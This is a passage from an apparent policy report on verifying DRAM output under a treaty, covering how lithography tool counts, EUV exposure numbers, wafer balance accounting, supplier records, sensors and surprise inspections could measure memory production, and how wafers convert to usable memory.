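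Tom's Hardware warns that the capacity figures for Chinese fabs rest largely on anonymous reports. Outside estimates could therefore expose a declaration that was wrong by half, but probably not one that was wrong by a tenth. The estimates also go out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues expect the four large makers to add 270,000 monthly wafer starts in 2027 and 395,000 in 2028, and SK Hynix has told suppliers it wants to reach roughly 1 million a month by 2030 or 2031.

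### From tools to wafers

Inspectors inside a fab could replace these estimates with a calculation:

capacity = (tools × wafers per hour × hours per month × effective uptime) ÷ exposures per wafer

"Wafers per hour" is the number of wafers a tool can expose in an hour, with one exposure pass per wafer. "Effective uptime" is the share of the month in which the tool exposes production wafers at that speed. It excludes time spent on repairs, adjustments, test runs and waiting for wafers.

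Suppose a fab has five EUV tools, each of which exposes 200 wafers an hour and works 70 per cent of the time. In a 30-day month of 720 hours, they can make 5 × 200 × 720 × 0.7 = 504,000 exposures. That supports 126,000 wafer starts a month if each wafer needs four EUV exposures, but only 84,000 if each needs six.

ASML's current EUV tools process about 220 wafers an hour, according to the Dutch technology site IO+, which is close to the speed used in this example. At 70 per cent uptime, one tool would make about 111,000 exposures a month. The 70 per cent is an assumption, because published speeds don't account for downtime.

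Small errors in the inputs can combine to produce a large error in the estimate. With 200 wafers an hour, 60 per cent uptime and seven exposures per wafer, the same five tools could support 62,000 starts. With 220 wafers an hour, 90 per cent uptime and five exposures, they could support 143,000. The calculation is less precise than the analysts' estimates unless inspectors can measure uptime and exposures at the fab.

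Tool speeds also change. ASML's chief executive expects its standard EUV tools to reach at least 330 wafers an hour at the start of the next decade, 50% more than today, according to Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*. Some of the gains come from upgrades to machines that customers already own. ASML carried out a significant number of these upgrades on its newest EUV model in 2025, according to Dassen's *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*. A fab could raise its capacity without buying a tool, so owners should have to declare upgrades as well as purchases.

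### EUV exposures differ from maker to maker

DRAM makers use EUV for only a few layers of each chip, and the number varies by maker. The table gives the reported number of EUV layers for each maker and node. Each EUV layer normally takes one exposure. A dash means the sources give no figure.

| Maker | 1a | 1b | 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 5 | – | 6 to 7 |
| SK Hynix | 1 | 4 | 5 to 6 |
| Micron | 0 | 0 | 1 |
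| CXMT | 0 | – | – |

The SK Hynix figures are from TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers*. Van Gerven reported in the trade magazine Bits&Chips that Samsung used five EUV layers in its 14-nanometre DDR5, which belongs to the 1a generation. TrendForce gives up to seven layers for Samsung's 1c. Chen's *Samsung enlarges 1c DRAM die size, yields stuck at 60%*, a repost of a press report, gives six or seven, down from a planned eight or nine.

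Micron made all its DRAM without EUV until 1-gamma, its version of the 1c node, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron is the last memory maker to join the EUV party*. Lee (2025) reported that Micron was using EUV on one layer of that node. Export controls prevent CXMT from buying EUV tools. Several of these numbers come from Korean trade reports with unnamed sources, so inspectors would have to check them against each fab's process records.

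The number of EUV tools is therefore a poor guide to the relative size of DRAM makers. Four EUV tools could expose each of Micron's 385,000 monthly wafers once, while Samsung would need 46 to expose each of its 720,000 wafers seven times, though neither company makes all its DRAM on its newest node. CXMT's 350,000 wafers would not show up in an EUV count.

A recent order by SK Hynix shows how hard it can be to infer new capacity from new tools. In March 2026 the company said it would buy about $8 billion worth of EUV tools from ASML by the end of 2027, the largest order any ASML customer had disclosed (Kim, 2026). An analyst at the brokerage Bernstein estimated that this sum would buy about 30 tools (Tom's Hardware, *SK hynix places record $8 billion order for ASML EUV lithography machines*).

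If each tool can make 111,000 exposures a month, 30 tools could make about 3.3 million, enough for about 550,000 new wafer starts at six exposures per wafer. That would double SK Hynix's capacity, but the company plans to add much less. M15X should reach about 80,000 starts a month in 2027, and each of the six cleanrooms in the first Yongin fab will add 60,000, at intervals of about six months, according to Tech Times.

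Upgrades to older lines could explain much of the difference. If SK Hynix adds 200,000 starts on its 1c node, with six EUV exposures each, it needs 11 tools. If it also converts 300,000 existing starts from 1a, with one exposure, to 1c, it needs 14 more. Such conversions are under way. TrendForce's *The Race to 2028* (2026) cites a report that 1c would grow from about 13 per cent of the company's DRAM production in the second quarter of 2026 to 34 per cent in the fourth. An analyst at the bank ING also thought SK Hynix had ordered early to secure tools before its competitors. Inspectors could not distinguish between these explanations using the tool count alone, so they would also need the declared starts by node.

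The number of exposures per wafer will keep changing. *ASML Investor Day takeaways* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that ASML expected the average for DRAM to rise from five in 2025 to between seven and ten in 2030. At ten exposures, the same tools would support half as many wafers as at five. But Samsung and SK Hynix plan to start using High-NA EUV, which prints finer patterns, in DRAM production by 2028. A fab could then replace several exposures with one, so the same number of tools might process more wafers.

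### Immersion tools and multiple patterning

Immersion tools, which are deep-ultraviolet machines with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, are a better common measure than EUV tools because all four large DRAM makers use them. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, says that most of the immersion tools sold to China in 2024 can process 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At 275 wafers an hour and 70 per cent uptime, one machine makes about 139,000 wafer exposures a month.

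A single immersion exposure can't print the finest lines on a modern memory chip. Fabs instead use multiple patterning, which builds the pattern in several stages. In the simplest version, the fab prints and etches every second line, then prints and etches the lines in between. Multiple patterning takes two to four exposures per layer, where an EUV tool might need one.

DRAM makers also use a self-aligned method. The fab prints coarse lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves two narrow walls for each. Doing this again leaves four. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT uses quadruple patterning on its newest node to reach a half-pitch (half the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next) of 11.95 nanometres. If CXMT uses the self-aligned method, it can start with a half-pitch four times as large, about 48 nanometres, which an immersion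 tool can print easily. This method needs fewer exposures but more deposition and etching, and usually some extra exposures to cut the lines to length.

A fab without EUV tools could need many more immersion tools. For example, if a DRAM wafer needs 20 immersion exposures and six EUV exposures, the fab might replace each EUV exposure with two to four immersion exposures, which would raise the immersion total to between 32 and 44.

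| For 100,000 wafer starts a month | Immersion exposures per wafer | Immersion tools needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fab with EUV | 20 | 15 |
| Fab without EUV, two exposures per replaced layer | 32 | 24 |
| Fab without EUV, four exposures per replaced layer | 44 | 32 |

The figure of 20 is only an illustration. The American Enterprise Institute counts more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7-nanometre logic chip, about a dozen of which need repeated exposures on immersion tools. DRAM has fewer layers, and its makers keep the exact number secret.

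On the same assumptions, CXMT would need between 81 and 112 immersion tools for 350,000 starts a month. That is plausible, since the American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese companies bought close to 90 in 2024 alone and have several hundred older and newer machines in all. But logic and NAND makers use many of these, so the national total is weak evidence of how many CXMT has.

CXMT may also soon change the calculation by adopting a new cell design. Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix bets on EUV to extend 6F-squared DRAM*, reported that SK Hynix would use EUV to keep its existing "6F²" cell while CXMT prepared a product with a smaller "4F²" cell. The names give the cell's area in terms of F, the size of the smallest feature on the chip. At the same feature size, a 4F² cell takes up a third less area, so CXMT can fit more memory on a wafer without printing finer lines. Inspectors would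 have to recalculate the number of exposures for this design.

### When another tool sets the limit

A fab can run only as fast as its slowest group of tools. Suppose its EUV tools can support 126,000 wafer starts a month, its immersion tools 110,000 and its etching machines 90,000. The fab's real capacity is 90,000, so the lithography calculation gives only an upper limit.

That error would let a fab grow unnoticed, as would a baseline set too high. If inspectors accepted 110,000 wafers a month as the fab's capacity, the owner could buy more etching machines and raise production by 20,000 without changing the lithography tools. Inspectors should therefore calculate the capacity of every major group of tools, including those for etching, deposition and implantation, and use the lowest result. This is laborious because there are many groups, but inspectors need to do the full calculation only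 once for each process and again whenever the owner adds tools.

Etching and deposition are especially likely to limit output at a fab without EUV, because self-aligned patterning uses so much of both. Suppliers preparing for SK Hynix's Yongin fab are also worried about bottlenecks, and industry participants told The Elec that a delay to one type of equipment could hold up an entire cleanroom, according to Tech Times. Lithography tools also sometimes stand idle. A Korean report translated on the forum SemiWiki claimed that Samsung already had unused EUV tools and planned to use them before buying many more.

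### Sales, servicing and tool logs

Inspectors could check a state's list of tools against the toolmakers' records. ASML, the only source of EUV tools, also accounts for 90 per cent of immersion shipments, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Most of the rest come from Nikon, of Japan. ASML (2026) expected to be able to make about 65 standard EUV tools and 130 immersion tools in 2026, and planned to raise both figures by 30 per cent for 2027. With so few machines, inspectors could track each one by serial number from the factory to the fab and eventually to the scrapyard.

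Public information would not be enough to count the tools. SK Hynix's filing gave the value of its order and the completion date, and the price also covered installation and other equipment, as Seok reported. The American Enterprise Institute puts the price of an EUV tool at $150–400 million, so an $8 billion order could pay for 20 to 53 tools. ASML told Reuters it could not comment on customers' plans. The treaty would therefore need the Netherlands and Japan to make their toolmakers report each sale, delivery and upgrade to the inspectorate in confidence. Reports should be frequent, because some deep-ultraviolet tools can arrive within three to six months of being ordered.

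Maintenance provides a second check. Immersion tools need specialist servicing about every six months, and ASML often provides it at customers' sites in China, according to the American Enterprise Institute. EUV tools are even harder to keep running without help. The engineering professor Kwon Seok-joon told the broadcaster SBS that parts and maintenance cost a quarter to a third of the tool's price each year (한, 2026, *"다음 세대는 정말 답이 없습니다" 삼성·SK가 싹쓸이한 EUV의 진짜 유통기한*). For a $200 million machine, that is $50–67 million a year. A delivery of EUV parts to a site with no declared EUV tools would be a clear reason for an inspection.

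The American Enterprise Institute wants allied governments to stop ASML from servicing certain tools in China, to slow Chinese chipmaking. A treaty body might prefer that ASML continue, because engineers who regularly work on a machine can confirm where it is and how much its owner uses it. A ban would also push China to train its own staff and make its own parts. The best policy depends on whether the treaty's members want to reduce China's capacity or to measure it.

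Lithography tools record how many wafers they process, when they stop and which mask they use. With these logs, inspectors could replace the assumed 70 per cent uptime with a measured figure. They could also compare the logged exposures with the fab's declared wafer starts. If a fab declared a steady 80,000 starts a month, with six EUV exposures per wafer, its EUV tools should have made about 480,000 exposures a month.

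Suppose the logs show 504,000 exposures, 24,000 more than the declared output requires. The extra exposures would be enough for 4,000 undeclared wafers, but they could also come from test wafers or from rework, in which a fab strips off a badly printed pattern and prints it again. Inspectors would need the fab's rework records and an actual count of its wafers to tell which.

An owner might also alter the logs. Toolmakers could make this harder by having each machine cryptographically sign its records, or by keeping their own copies of diagnostic data. Worn parts provide another check. If a light source needs replacing after a year of low reported use, the machine has probably exposed more wafers than the owner declared.

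### Shared tools and connected fabs

Many lithography tools that make DRAM also make other chips. Samsung uses EUV for both memory and the logic chips it makes for other companies, and Kwon told SBS that how it divides the tools between them is a trade secret. Immersion tools are even harder to assign because NAND makers use them too. YMTC's next fab will make both NAND and DRAM.

The cautious approach is to start by treating every shared tool as a DRAM tool. For example, a mixed site with ten immersion tools can make about 1.39 million exposures a month. If each DRAM wafer needs 38 exposures, the site could start up to 36,000 DRAM wafers a month. If the owner declares only 10,000, which would use 380,000 exposures, the logs should show that the remaining capacity went to NAND or stood idle. Inspectors could check this by matching the mask numbers in the logs with a list of masks for each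 product, without seeing the mask designs.

Some companies connect neighbouring fabs with enclosed bridges and move wafers between the buildings for different steps. Calculating each building's capacity separately would then be misleading. Suppose Building A has the five EUV tools from the earlier example and starts 50,000 wafers a month, while Building B has none and starts 34,000. Each wafer needs six EUV exposures. The tools in Building A expose wafers from both buildings, and the combined 84,000 starts use their full capacity. Separate calculations would show Building A with enough unused EUV capacity for another 34,000 wafers a month, and Building B unable to finish its own.

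Inspectors should treat connected buildings as one fab, with one list of tools and one capacity figure. They would still need to know where each bridge leads, because an undeclared bridge could link a declared fab to uncounted tools. The same rule should apply to sites that truck wafers between them for a few process steps, although those wafers would be easier to stop and count.

### Tools outside the records and undeclared fabs

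Sales records that start when a treaty begins would miss the machines that states already own. The American Enterprise Institute says that gradual tightening of Dutch export controls gave Chinese companies two years to stockpile equipment. The first inventory would therefore have to include past sales, and owners would have to show inspectors each machine, including any still in crates. If they had scrapped a tool, they would need to prove it.

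Second-hand tools are harder to track. Chipmakers sell older machines through dealers, who may refurbish them or break them up for parts. A state could also try to buy components separately and assemble a tool itself, though the American Enterprise Institute considers this much harder than buying a complete one. Registering every resale would help, as would monitoring a few parts that are difficult to copy, such as lenses and light sources.

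Chinese-made tools pose a larger long-term problem, because foreign suppliers will have no record of them. *中은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'* (박 and 황, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that advanced Chinese deep-ultraviolet tools were still in trials at companies including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. CXMT is speeding up its own tests of Chinese equipment, according to *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26* (Li, 2026). If these efforts succeed, the tool count will slowly lose its value in China unless the country opens its toolmakers' factories to inspectors.

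Even a small undeclared fab could matter. At 32 to 44 immersion exposures per wafer, a fab starting 20,000 wafers a month would need only five to seven immersion tools and no EUV tools. Chinese companies bought more than ten times that many immersion tools in 2024. If monitors lost track of a few machines in a fleet of several hundred, they could miss the most important equipment for such a fab.

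The rest of the fab would be harder to hide. It would need a large cleanroom, a reliable supply of electricity, very pure water and gases, and hundreds of other machines, some of them from foreign suppliers. Other companies may also cluster around a large fab. Wang and colleagues describe a plant at CXMT's Hefei site that supplies most of the company's bulk gases, and two packaging and testing firms separated from the fab by only a street or a wall. One of these firms earns more than 99 per cent of its revenue from CXMT. A secret fab could send its chips elsewhere for packaging, but that would involve more people and create more records.

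Inspectors could combine these clues with the tool records. One missing immersion tool is weak evidence by itself, because the owner may have sold it for parts. If several are missing and a new building nearby has a gas plant and frequent visits from equipment engineers, the inspectorate should have the right to look inside. This method is likely to work best against a large fab with imported tools, and could miss a small fab in an existing industrial complex that uses Chinese machines and local engineers.

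## Counting wafers inside the fab

### Capacity and actual output

A fab's tools limit how much it can make, but the owner may use only part of that capacity. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) puts the industry's utilisation at roughly 95 per cent in the strongest booms and as low as 50 per cent in bad slumps. A fab with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month could therefore start anywhere from 50,000 to 95,000 with the same tools, and inspectors who only counted tools would not detect the difference. For the four largest makers together, at their projected capacity for the end of 2026, that difference would exceed 900,000 wafers a month.

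Even the trade press sometimes confuses capacity with output. The headline of TechSpot's article on CXMT compares the company's monthly capacity in 2020 (40,000 wafers) with its quarterly output at the end of 2025, which makes a sixfold rise look eighteenfold.

Inspectors should judge idle capacity against the state of the market. Patel and colleagues point out that most of a fab's costs are sunk, so the owner gains by running wafers as long as the memory sells for more than the cash cost of making it. During a shortage like that of 2026, inspectors should therefore question an owner who declares 60 per cent utilisation. In a slump, however, many honest companies leave tools idle, and a state could use the spare machines to make undeclared wafers at little extra cost.

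### Following a wafer through the fab

Blank wafers reach the fab in sealed boxes, and many already have an identity mark. SEMI's T7 standard describes a grid of dots, normally cut by laser, on the back of a 300-millimetre wafer. Another SEMI standard, M12, covers serial numbers on the front. The T7 code measures 4 millimetres by 1 and contains an eight-character wafer number, a two-character supplier code and two check characters, according to Barcodesoft, which sells software for producing it. The check characters help a scanner catch reading errors, but they don't prevent forgery. Anyone with a suitable laser could copy the code onto another wafer, and inspectors would discover the copy only if they read the marks on both wafers.

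The fab moves the blank wafers into carriers, which are sealed plastic pods with 25 slots. A fab starting 100,000 wafers a month fills at least 4,000 carriers a month. Small vehicles on overhead rails take the carriers from tool to tool, stopping at storage racks in between. The fab's production software, usually called a manufacturing execution system, schedules these moves and selects the recipe, or list of settings, for each step.

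Tools from different makers can exchange information with this software because they follow common standards. SEMI's E87 standard covers carriers, and E90 covers individual wafers. Wafer fabs use this family of standards almost universally, according to 3D InCites' *GEM and GEM300 Adoption*, an article by a supplier of factory software. With E87, a tool can confirm that the right carrier has arrived and that wafers are in the expected slots. E90 adds a time-stamped record each time a wafer moves, for example from its slot to a robot arm and then into a process chamber. It also has a procedure for wafers the system has lost.

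Counting carriers is easier than counting wafers, but it is a poor substitute. 3D InCites explains that the E87 standard works even if a tool's carrier reader is missing or broken, and that a related standard lets wafers arrive in one carrier and leave in another. An owner could also declare a carrier half empty and fill the remaining slots with undeclared wafers, so inspectors need to know which slots are full.

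The fab scraps wafers that break or fail an inspection. The rest go to electrical testing, where the test machine saves its results in a wafer map. PDF Solutions' *SEMI E142* describes SEMI's standard structure for these maps, which includes data for each location on the wafer. If every tested wafer has one map, inspectors can count the maps without opening them, so they don't learn the company's yield. The tested wafers then leave for cutting and packaging.

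### Which records the owner controls

These systems produce a detailed history of each wafer, but almost all of it passes through the owner's computers. Under SEMI's E90 standard, tools must supply information about the wafers inside them, and the factory system manages that information. Each wafer appears in hundreds of tool and transport records, which would be tedious to remove by hand, but an owner could alter the software to omit or delete every record of certain wafers automatically. Agreement among one company's records is therefore only modest evidence that they are true.

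Inspectors could create a smaller set of records that the owner does not control.

| Stage | Owner's record | Inspectorate's own record |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Receipts for blank wafers | Count of sealed boxes; marks read from a sample |
| Start | First process step in the production software | Counter where blanks enter the production area |
| Production | Tool and transport logs | Surprise checks of carriers and their contents |
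| Scrap | Wafer identity and reason | Weight and marks of scrapped wafers in a locked cage |
| Test | One map per wafer | Count of wafers entering the test area |
| Exit | Shipping documents | Counter where finished wafers leave |

The counters at the entrance and exit are the most useful of these. A fab's loading equipment already detects which slots of a carrier are full. The inspectorate could count wafers with a similar sensor in its own sealed box, without photographing their circuits. At 4,000 carriers a month, one carrier would pass through each counter about every 11 minutes, so the check need not slow production.

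Smugglers would try to avoid the counters. A 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 128 grams, so one person can carry 25 of them. Staff, rubbish, spare parts and crates of equipment leave a fab every day, and fire exits must stay usable. Inspectors would need cameras or seals on every opening large enough for a wafer, including any bridges to neighbouring buildings. The treaty should also forbid the owner from cutting wafers inside the counted area, because someone could then carry out hundreds of dies in a coat pocket.

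### The wafer balance over one quarter

The sample declaration's balance for wafers in process fits in a single equation, which inspectors could fill in with their own counts:

opening stock + starts − finished wafers − scrap − closing stock = unexplained difference

"Stock" here means wafers in process, and inspectors also subtract any that the fab sends elsewhere unfinished.

A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month is about the size of each of CXMT's three working fabs. If a wafer takes just under three months to finish, the fab has about 290,000 in process at any time. The table below gives invented figures for such a fab over one quarter, with a separate balance for blank wafers.

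| | Blank wafers | DRAM wafers in process |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 75,000 | 290,000 |
| Added | 310,000 new; 30,000 reclaimed | 300,000 started |
| Removed | 300,000 started as DRAM; 41,000 used for tests | 291,000 finished; 6,000 scrapped |
| Expected closing stock | 74,000 | 293,000 |
| Closing stock counted | 74,000 | 290,500 |
| Unexplained difference | 0 | 2,500 |

The count of blank wafers balances, but 2,500 DRAM wafers are missing. They make up less than 1 per cent of the quarter's starts but hold about 2.5 million chips before losses. Someone may have removed them, the fab may have broken them without recording it, or the inspectors may have miscounted. How seriously to take the gap depends on the size of the fab's normal counting errors.

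**Production time.** Most wafers that a fab finishes in a quarter were started in the previous one, so inspectors can't just compare starts with output. Suppose a fab has long run at half capacity and then raises its starts from 50,000 to 95,000 wafers a month. If production takes three months, the fab will start 285,000 wafers over the next quarter but finish only about 150,000. The number of wafers on the production line will have grown by the difference, 135,000, and an inspector who forgot to count them might accuse the owner of diverting them. The delay also gives inspectors about three months' warning of a jump in output, because they can see the jump in starts first.

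Counting the closing stock, the wafers still in process, is the hardest part of the balance. In the example they fill at least 11,600 carriers, many of them moving. The owner can't halt the line for a stocktake, because some wafers spoil if they wait too long between steps. Inspectors could instead pick a moment, demand a list of every carrier's location, and immediately check a random sample. They could check wafers inside furnaces and vacuum chambers only after the tools released them.

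The owner could hide the 2,500 missing wafers by claiming to have scrapped 8,500 instead of 6,000. To prevent this, the fab should keep scrapped wafers and fragments in a locked cage until inspectors have examined them. Six thousand wafers weigh only about 770 kilograms, so they are practical to store and weigh. If the owner had invented 2,500 of the 8,500, the scrap in the cage would weigh about 320 kilograms too little. Inspectors should also read the marks on a sample, in case the owner has made up the weight with old test wafers.

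**Test and reclaimed wafers.** A reclaiming company can strip and polish used test wafers so that the fab can use them again. The owner in the example could also cheat by declaring 41,000 test wafers, using only 36,000 and secretly putting the other 5,000 into DRAM production. The balance for blank wafers would still come out at zero. Inspectors would catch this only by counting the used test wafers in storage, in the scrap cage and in the reclaiming company's receipts, where they would find 5,000 fewer than declared. Reclaiming companies should therefore report to the inspectorate as well, and record the old and new identity of any wafer that loses its mark in polishing.

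### Checking the suppliers of blank wafers

An owner who hides DRAM production still has to obtain blank wafers. Suppliers know how many they have sold and to whom, so the inspectorate could compare their sales lists with a fab's receipts, matching individual wafer numbers if necessary. This would be the best outside check on wafer starts, as long as every supplier took part.

Until recently, that would have required the cooperation of only a few companies. Five suppliers based in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Germany made 98 per cent of 300-millimetre wafers in 2021, according to Silverado's *China's Underestimated Semiconductor Silicon Wafer Industry* (2026). But Chinese companies' share of world capacity for semiconductor wafers of all sizes grew from 3 per cent in 2020 to 28 per cent in 2025. A forecast from late 2025 estimated that local producers would meet 45 per cent of China's demand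 for 300-millimetre wafers that year, up from 25 per cent in 2022.

One Chinese supplier could now meet all of CXMT's demand for wafers. Eswin, based in Xi'an, makes and sells more than 1 million 300-millimetre wafers a month, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Xi'an Eswin tops 1 million monthly 12-inch wafer sales and output* (2026). That is nearly three times CXMT's projected capacity for the end of 2026. Eswin also supplies many other chipmakers, but it is so large that foreign suppliers' records alone could not rule out secret deliveries of blank wafers to a Chinese fab. China would have to give the inspectorate access to its wafer makers' records, and probably to their factories.

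Published statistics are far too coarse to replace those books. SEMI (2026) reported worldwide silicon shipments of 3,756 million square inches in the third quarter of 2026, without a margin of error. That is enough for about 34 million 300-millimetre wafers, so the example fab's 300,000 starts would be less than 1 per cent of the total. SEMI rounds to the nearest million square inches, or about 9,100 wafers. Normal growth is much larger than any likely diversion. SEMI (2026) reported that shipments rose by 9.1 per cent between the first and second quarters, equivalent to 2.7 million 300-millimetre wafers. Silverado adds that SEMI's data mostly cover producers outside China.

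Customs records have similar problems. Silverado reports that China imported 839 tonnes of silicon wafers in the first four months of 2026, but some of the trade under these customs codes appears to be in products for other industries. If all 839 tonnes were 300-millimetre wafers, they would number about 6.6 million, so a 1 per cent error would hide 66,000 wafers. Trade data could reveal a large unexplained flow into a country, but only suppliers' records could show that a particular fab had received 5,000 wafers too many.

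Blanks also keep for a long time in sealed boxes, so a state that expected a treaty could stockpile them beforehand. The first inventory would therefore have to cover blanks and their past sales as well as lithography tools.

### Electricity, chemicals and satellite images

Electricity use can show whether a fab is running, but only roughly how many wafers it makes. Much of the power goes to air filters, pumps and cooling systems that run regardless of production. Suppose 60 per cent of a full fab's consumption is fixed, and the rest rises with the number of wafers. If the fab goes from 50 to 95 per cent utilisation, its consumption increases by about 22 per cent, which inspectors would easily notice. But adding 3,000 wafers to 97,000 would raise consumption by only about 1.2 per cent, and hot weather could cause the same increase.

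Good industrial meters already measure power use to within half a per cent, so the difficulty is knowing how much power the fab should have used. Meters on individual tools would be more informative, because they could show whether a machine that the owner declares idle repeatedly draws the power it needs to process wafers.

Gas and chemical use is tied more directly to production. Each wafer needs light-sensitive coating, developer, etching gas and polishing fluid in amounts that depend on the recipe, but engineers constantly try to reduce those amounts. If a fab used 3 per cent less of a chemical per wafer without telling the inspectorate, it could process about 3,000 extra wafers a month with supplies meant for 100,000. The zirconium compounds that DRAM makers use to insulate their capacitors are a much better indicator than nitrogen, because they have few other uses in a memory fab, while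 nitrogen flows through many tools even when they are idle. Tracking several specialised materials would therefore be more useful than measuring the total volume of gas, especially at a site that makes both DRAM and NAND.

At CXMT's Hefei site, a neighbouring plant supplies most of the bulk gases, so inspectors could read the meters on the pipes between the two. Bottled chemicals are harder to track, since the fab's owner can store them for months or bring them from another fab.

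Satellites can't count wafers, because wafers are kept indoors. The best commercial images show details about 30 centimetres across, enough to reveal a new building, a gas plant or a large increase in traffic. Thermal images can show whether cooling equipment is warm, although each pixel from the Landsat satellites' thermal sensor is about 100 metres across on the ground, so the heat of neighbouring buildings may blend together. Satellite images are adequate for finding a fab that should not exist, or one that is running when its owner says it has closed, but they would not show that a declared fab was making 3 per cent too many wafers.

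### Permanent inspectors, surprise visits and sensors

The closest precedent for a counter at a factory door comes from nuclear arms control. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 let the United States and the Soviet Union each keep up to 30 resident inspectors beside a missile plant in the other's country, the Americans at Votkinsk and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. The inspectors watched the exits day and night and checked vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile. The START I treaty of 1991 used the same method, known as portal monitoring. New START dropped it in 2010, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

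Portal monitoring would be harder at a memory fab than at a missile plant. A missile plant makes relatively few missiles, and each needs a heavy vehicle, so a guard with a tape measure could rule out most of the traffic. The example fab sends out nearly 100,000 wafers a month, and any small van could carry a few thousand. Inspectors would have to rely on sensors for routine counting and use their own time for exceptions, such as a broken counter, an ambulance or a crate too large to scan.

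Placing a team of 30 at each of the 11 main sites of the four largest DRAM makers would require 330 inspectors, plus relief staff and teams for smaller companies. The memory industry could easily afford that. But memory makers would strongly resist having foreign specialists inside the cleanroom every day, because permanent teams see a great deal of a company's work.

Surprise visits cost less and would let inspectors check whether the owner's records match the wafers on the line. The three main inspection treaties between Washington and Moscow, INF, START I and New START, allowed between 10 and 28 visits a year, and the inspectors mostly counted and measured. DRAM's long production time would help inspectors, because each undeclared wafer has to stay in the fab for about three months. If they visited at random times, an average of once a month, they would have about three chances to find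 it. With one visit a year, they would have about a one-in-four chance of coming while it was there.

Advance notice of inspections matters less if the inspectorate already has sensors or cameras counting wafers at the fab's exits. Under its strongest safeguards agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency can visit a wide range of nuclear-related sites with 24 hours' notice. A fab owner could load 100 wafer carriers onto a lorry in that time, but would have to take them past the sensors or cameras. Many unfinished wafers would also spoil outside the fab.

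Remote sensors monitor the fab between visits. They include the counters, cameras at other openings, power meters on selected tools and seals on idle machines. Seals would be particularly useful in a slump. If a fab were running at half capacity, inspectors could seal some of its unused lithography tools, and unbroken seals would show that nobody had used them. The owner would need a quick way to have the seals removed when demand returned, and engineers would still need supervised access for maintenance.

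Fab staff could also tell inspectors about hidden wafers. Scher and Thiergart recommend physical inspections and security cameras for data centres, and they consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to work for many kinds of agreement. Interviews and whistleblower programmes should also work in a fab, because an owner could not hide thousands of wafers from the production software without help from programmers, shift managers and probably the staff who test and pack them. Inspectors could interview these people in private, though few of them would feel safe enough to talk in an authoritarian state.

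It would be sensible to station inspectors at each fab for the first inventory, and perhaps the first year, while they learn its layout and normal errors. After that, most of the monitoring could be done with sensors and frequent surprise visits, and a permanent team could return if a fab's accounts repeatedly failed to balance.

Better wafer counts at declared fabs give a government that wants to cheat more reason to build a small secret fab elsewhere, as some states might do. No state is publicly known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, the standard inspection agreements for states without nuclear weapons. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under such agreements, and routine inspections failed to reveal them. As wafer counts improve, the DRAM treaty will therefore depend more on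 tracing missing tools and undeclared deliveries of blank wafers.

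## Converting wafers into usable memory

Even when a fab's wafer account balances, inspectors still don't know how much memory the wafers became. The 2,500 wafers missing from the example fab might hold about 700 terabytes or more than 7,000, depending on the type of memory, the process node and the yield. Accelerators need gigabytes, so a treaty on AI has to narrow that range. The conversion is a single multiplication:

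usable memory = wafers × dies per wafer × gigabits per die × die yield × stacking yield

The last factor applies only to HBM, because makers don't have to bond the other types into stacks. A terabyte is 8,000 gigabits, so dividing the result by 8,000 gives terabytes.

### The factors and who knows them

The number of dies per wafer depends mainly on the size of the die. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, but a grid of rectangles leaves incomplete dies around the edge. Engineers often use this approximation, where d is the diameter of the wafer and A the area of one die:

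dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

For a die of 65 square millimetres, the first part gives 1,087 and the second subtracts 83, leaving about 1,005. The 65 is an assumption, consistent with the usual figure of roughly a thousand dies per wafer. Makers rarely publish die sizes, but anyone who buys a memory chip can open the package and measure the die, so a maker can keep the size secret only until the chip goes on sale.

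Gigabits per die is the easiest factor to find, because makers advertise it. Micron's HBM4 stack holds 36 gigabytes in 12 layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026). Each die therefore holds 3 gigabytes, or 24 gigabits. The treaty would still have to define its units, because memory makers count a gigabit as 2<sup>30</sup> bits, about 7 per cent more than a billion. Confusing the two would cause a larger error than most mistakes in counting wafers.

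Die yield is much harder for outsiders to learn. The manufacturer measures it on every wafer but rarely discloses it, because rivals could use it to work out what each chip costs to make. Wang and colleagues put the normal industry yield for a mature 1z process at 85 to 90 per cent. If 87 per cent of the dies in the example work, and each holds 16 gigabits, each wafer provides about 1.75 terabytes.

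The HBM maker knows its stacking yield, as does any outside firm that does the stacking. One bad layer can ruin a stack, so taller stacks have lower yields. Suppose 70 per cent of eight-layer stacks work, and every layer has the same independent chance of success. Each layer then succeeds 95.6 per cent of the time. At that rate, 59 per cent of 12-layer stacks would work, and 49 per cent of 16-layer stacks. Real layers don't fail independently, because heat and bending can damage several at once, but yield still falls as layers are added. Wang and colleagues give the extra wafer use and greater losses of 16-layer stacks as one reason to expect 12-layer stacks in Nvidia's forthcoming Rubin Ultra accelerator.

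Yield also depends on what the buyer will accept. Nvidia asked for HBM4 that runs at up to 11.7 gigabits per second on each connection, against 8 in the industry standard, according to ZDNet Korea's *삼성·SK HBM, 올해도 잘 팔린다...양사 도합 300억Gb 달할 듯* (2026). SK Hynix struggled to reach the top speed, mainly because too little power got to the highest layers of the stack. But Nvidia also buys slower stacks, including some at 10 gigabits per second. A state short of AI memory might accept even slower parts, and use dies or stacks that a commercial maker would throw away. Its usable yield would then be higher than the yield in the company's records.

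### What a newer node adds

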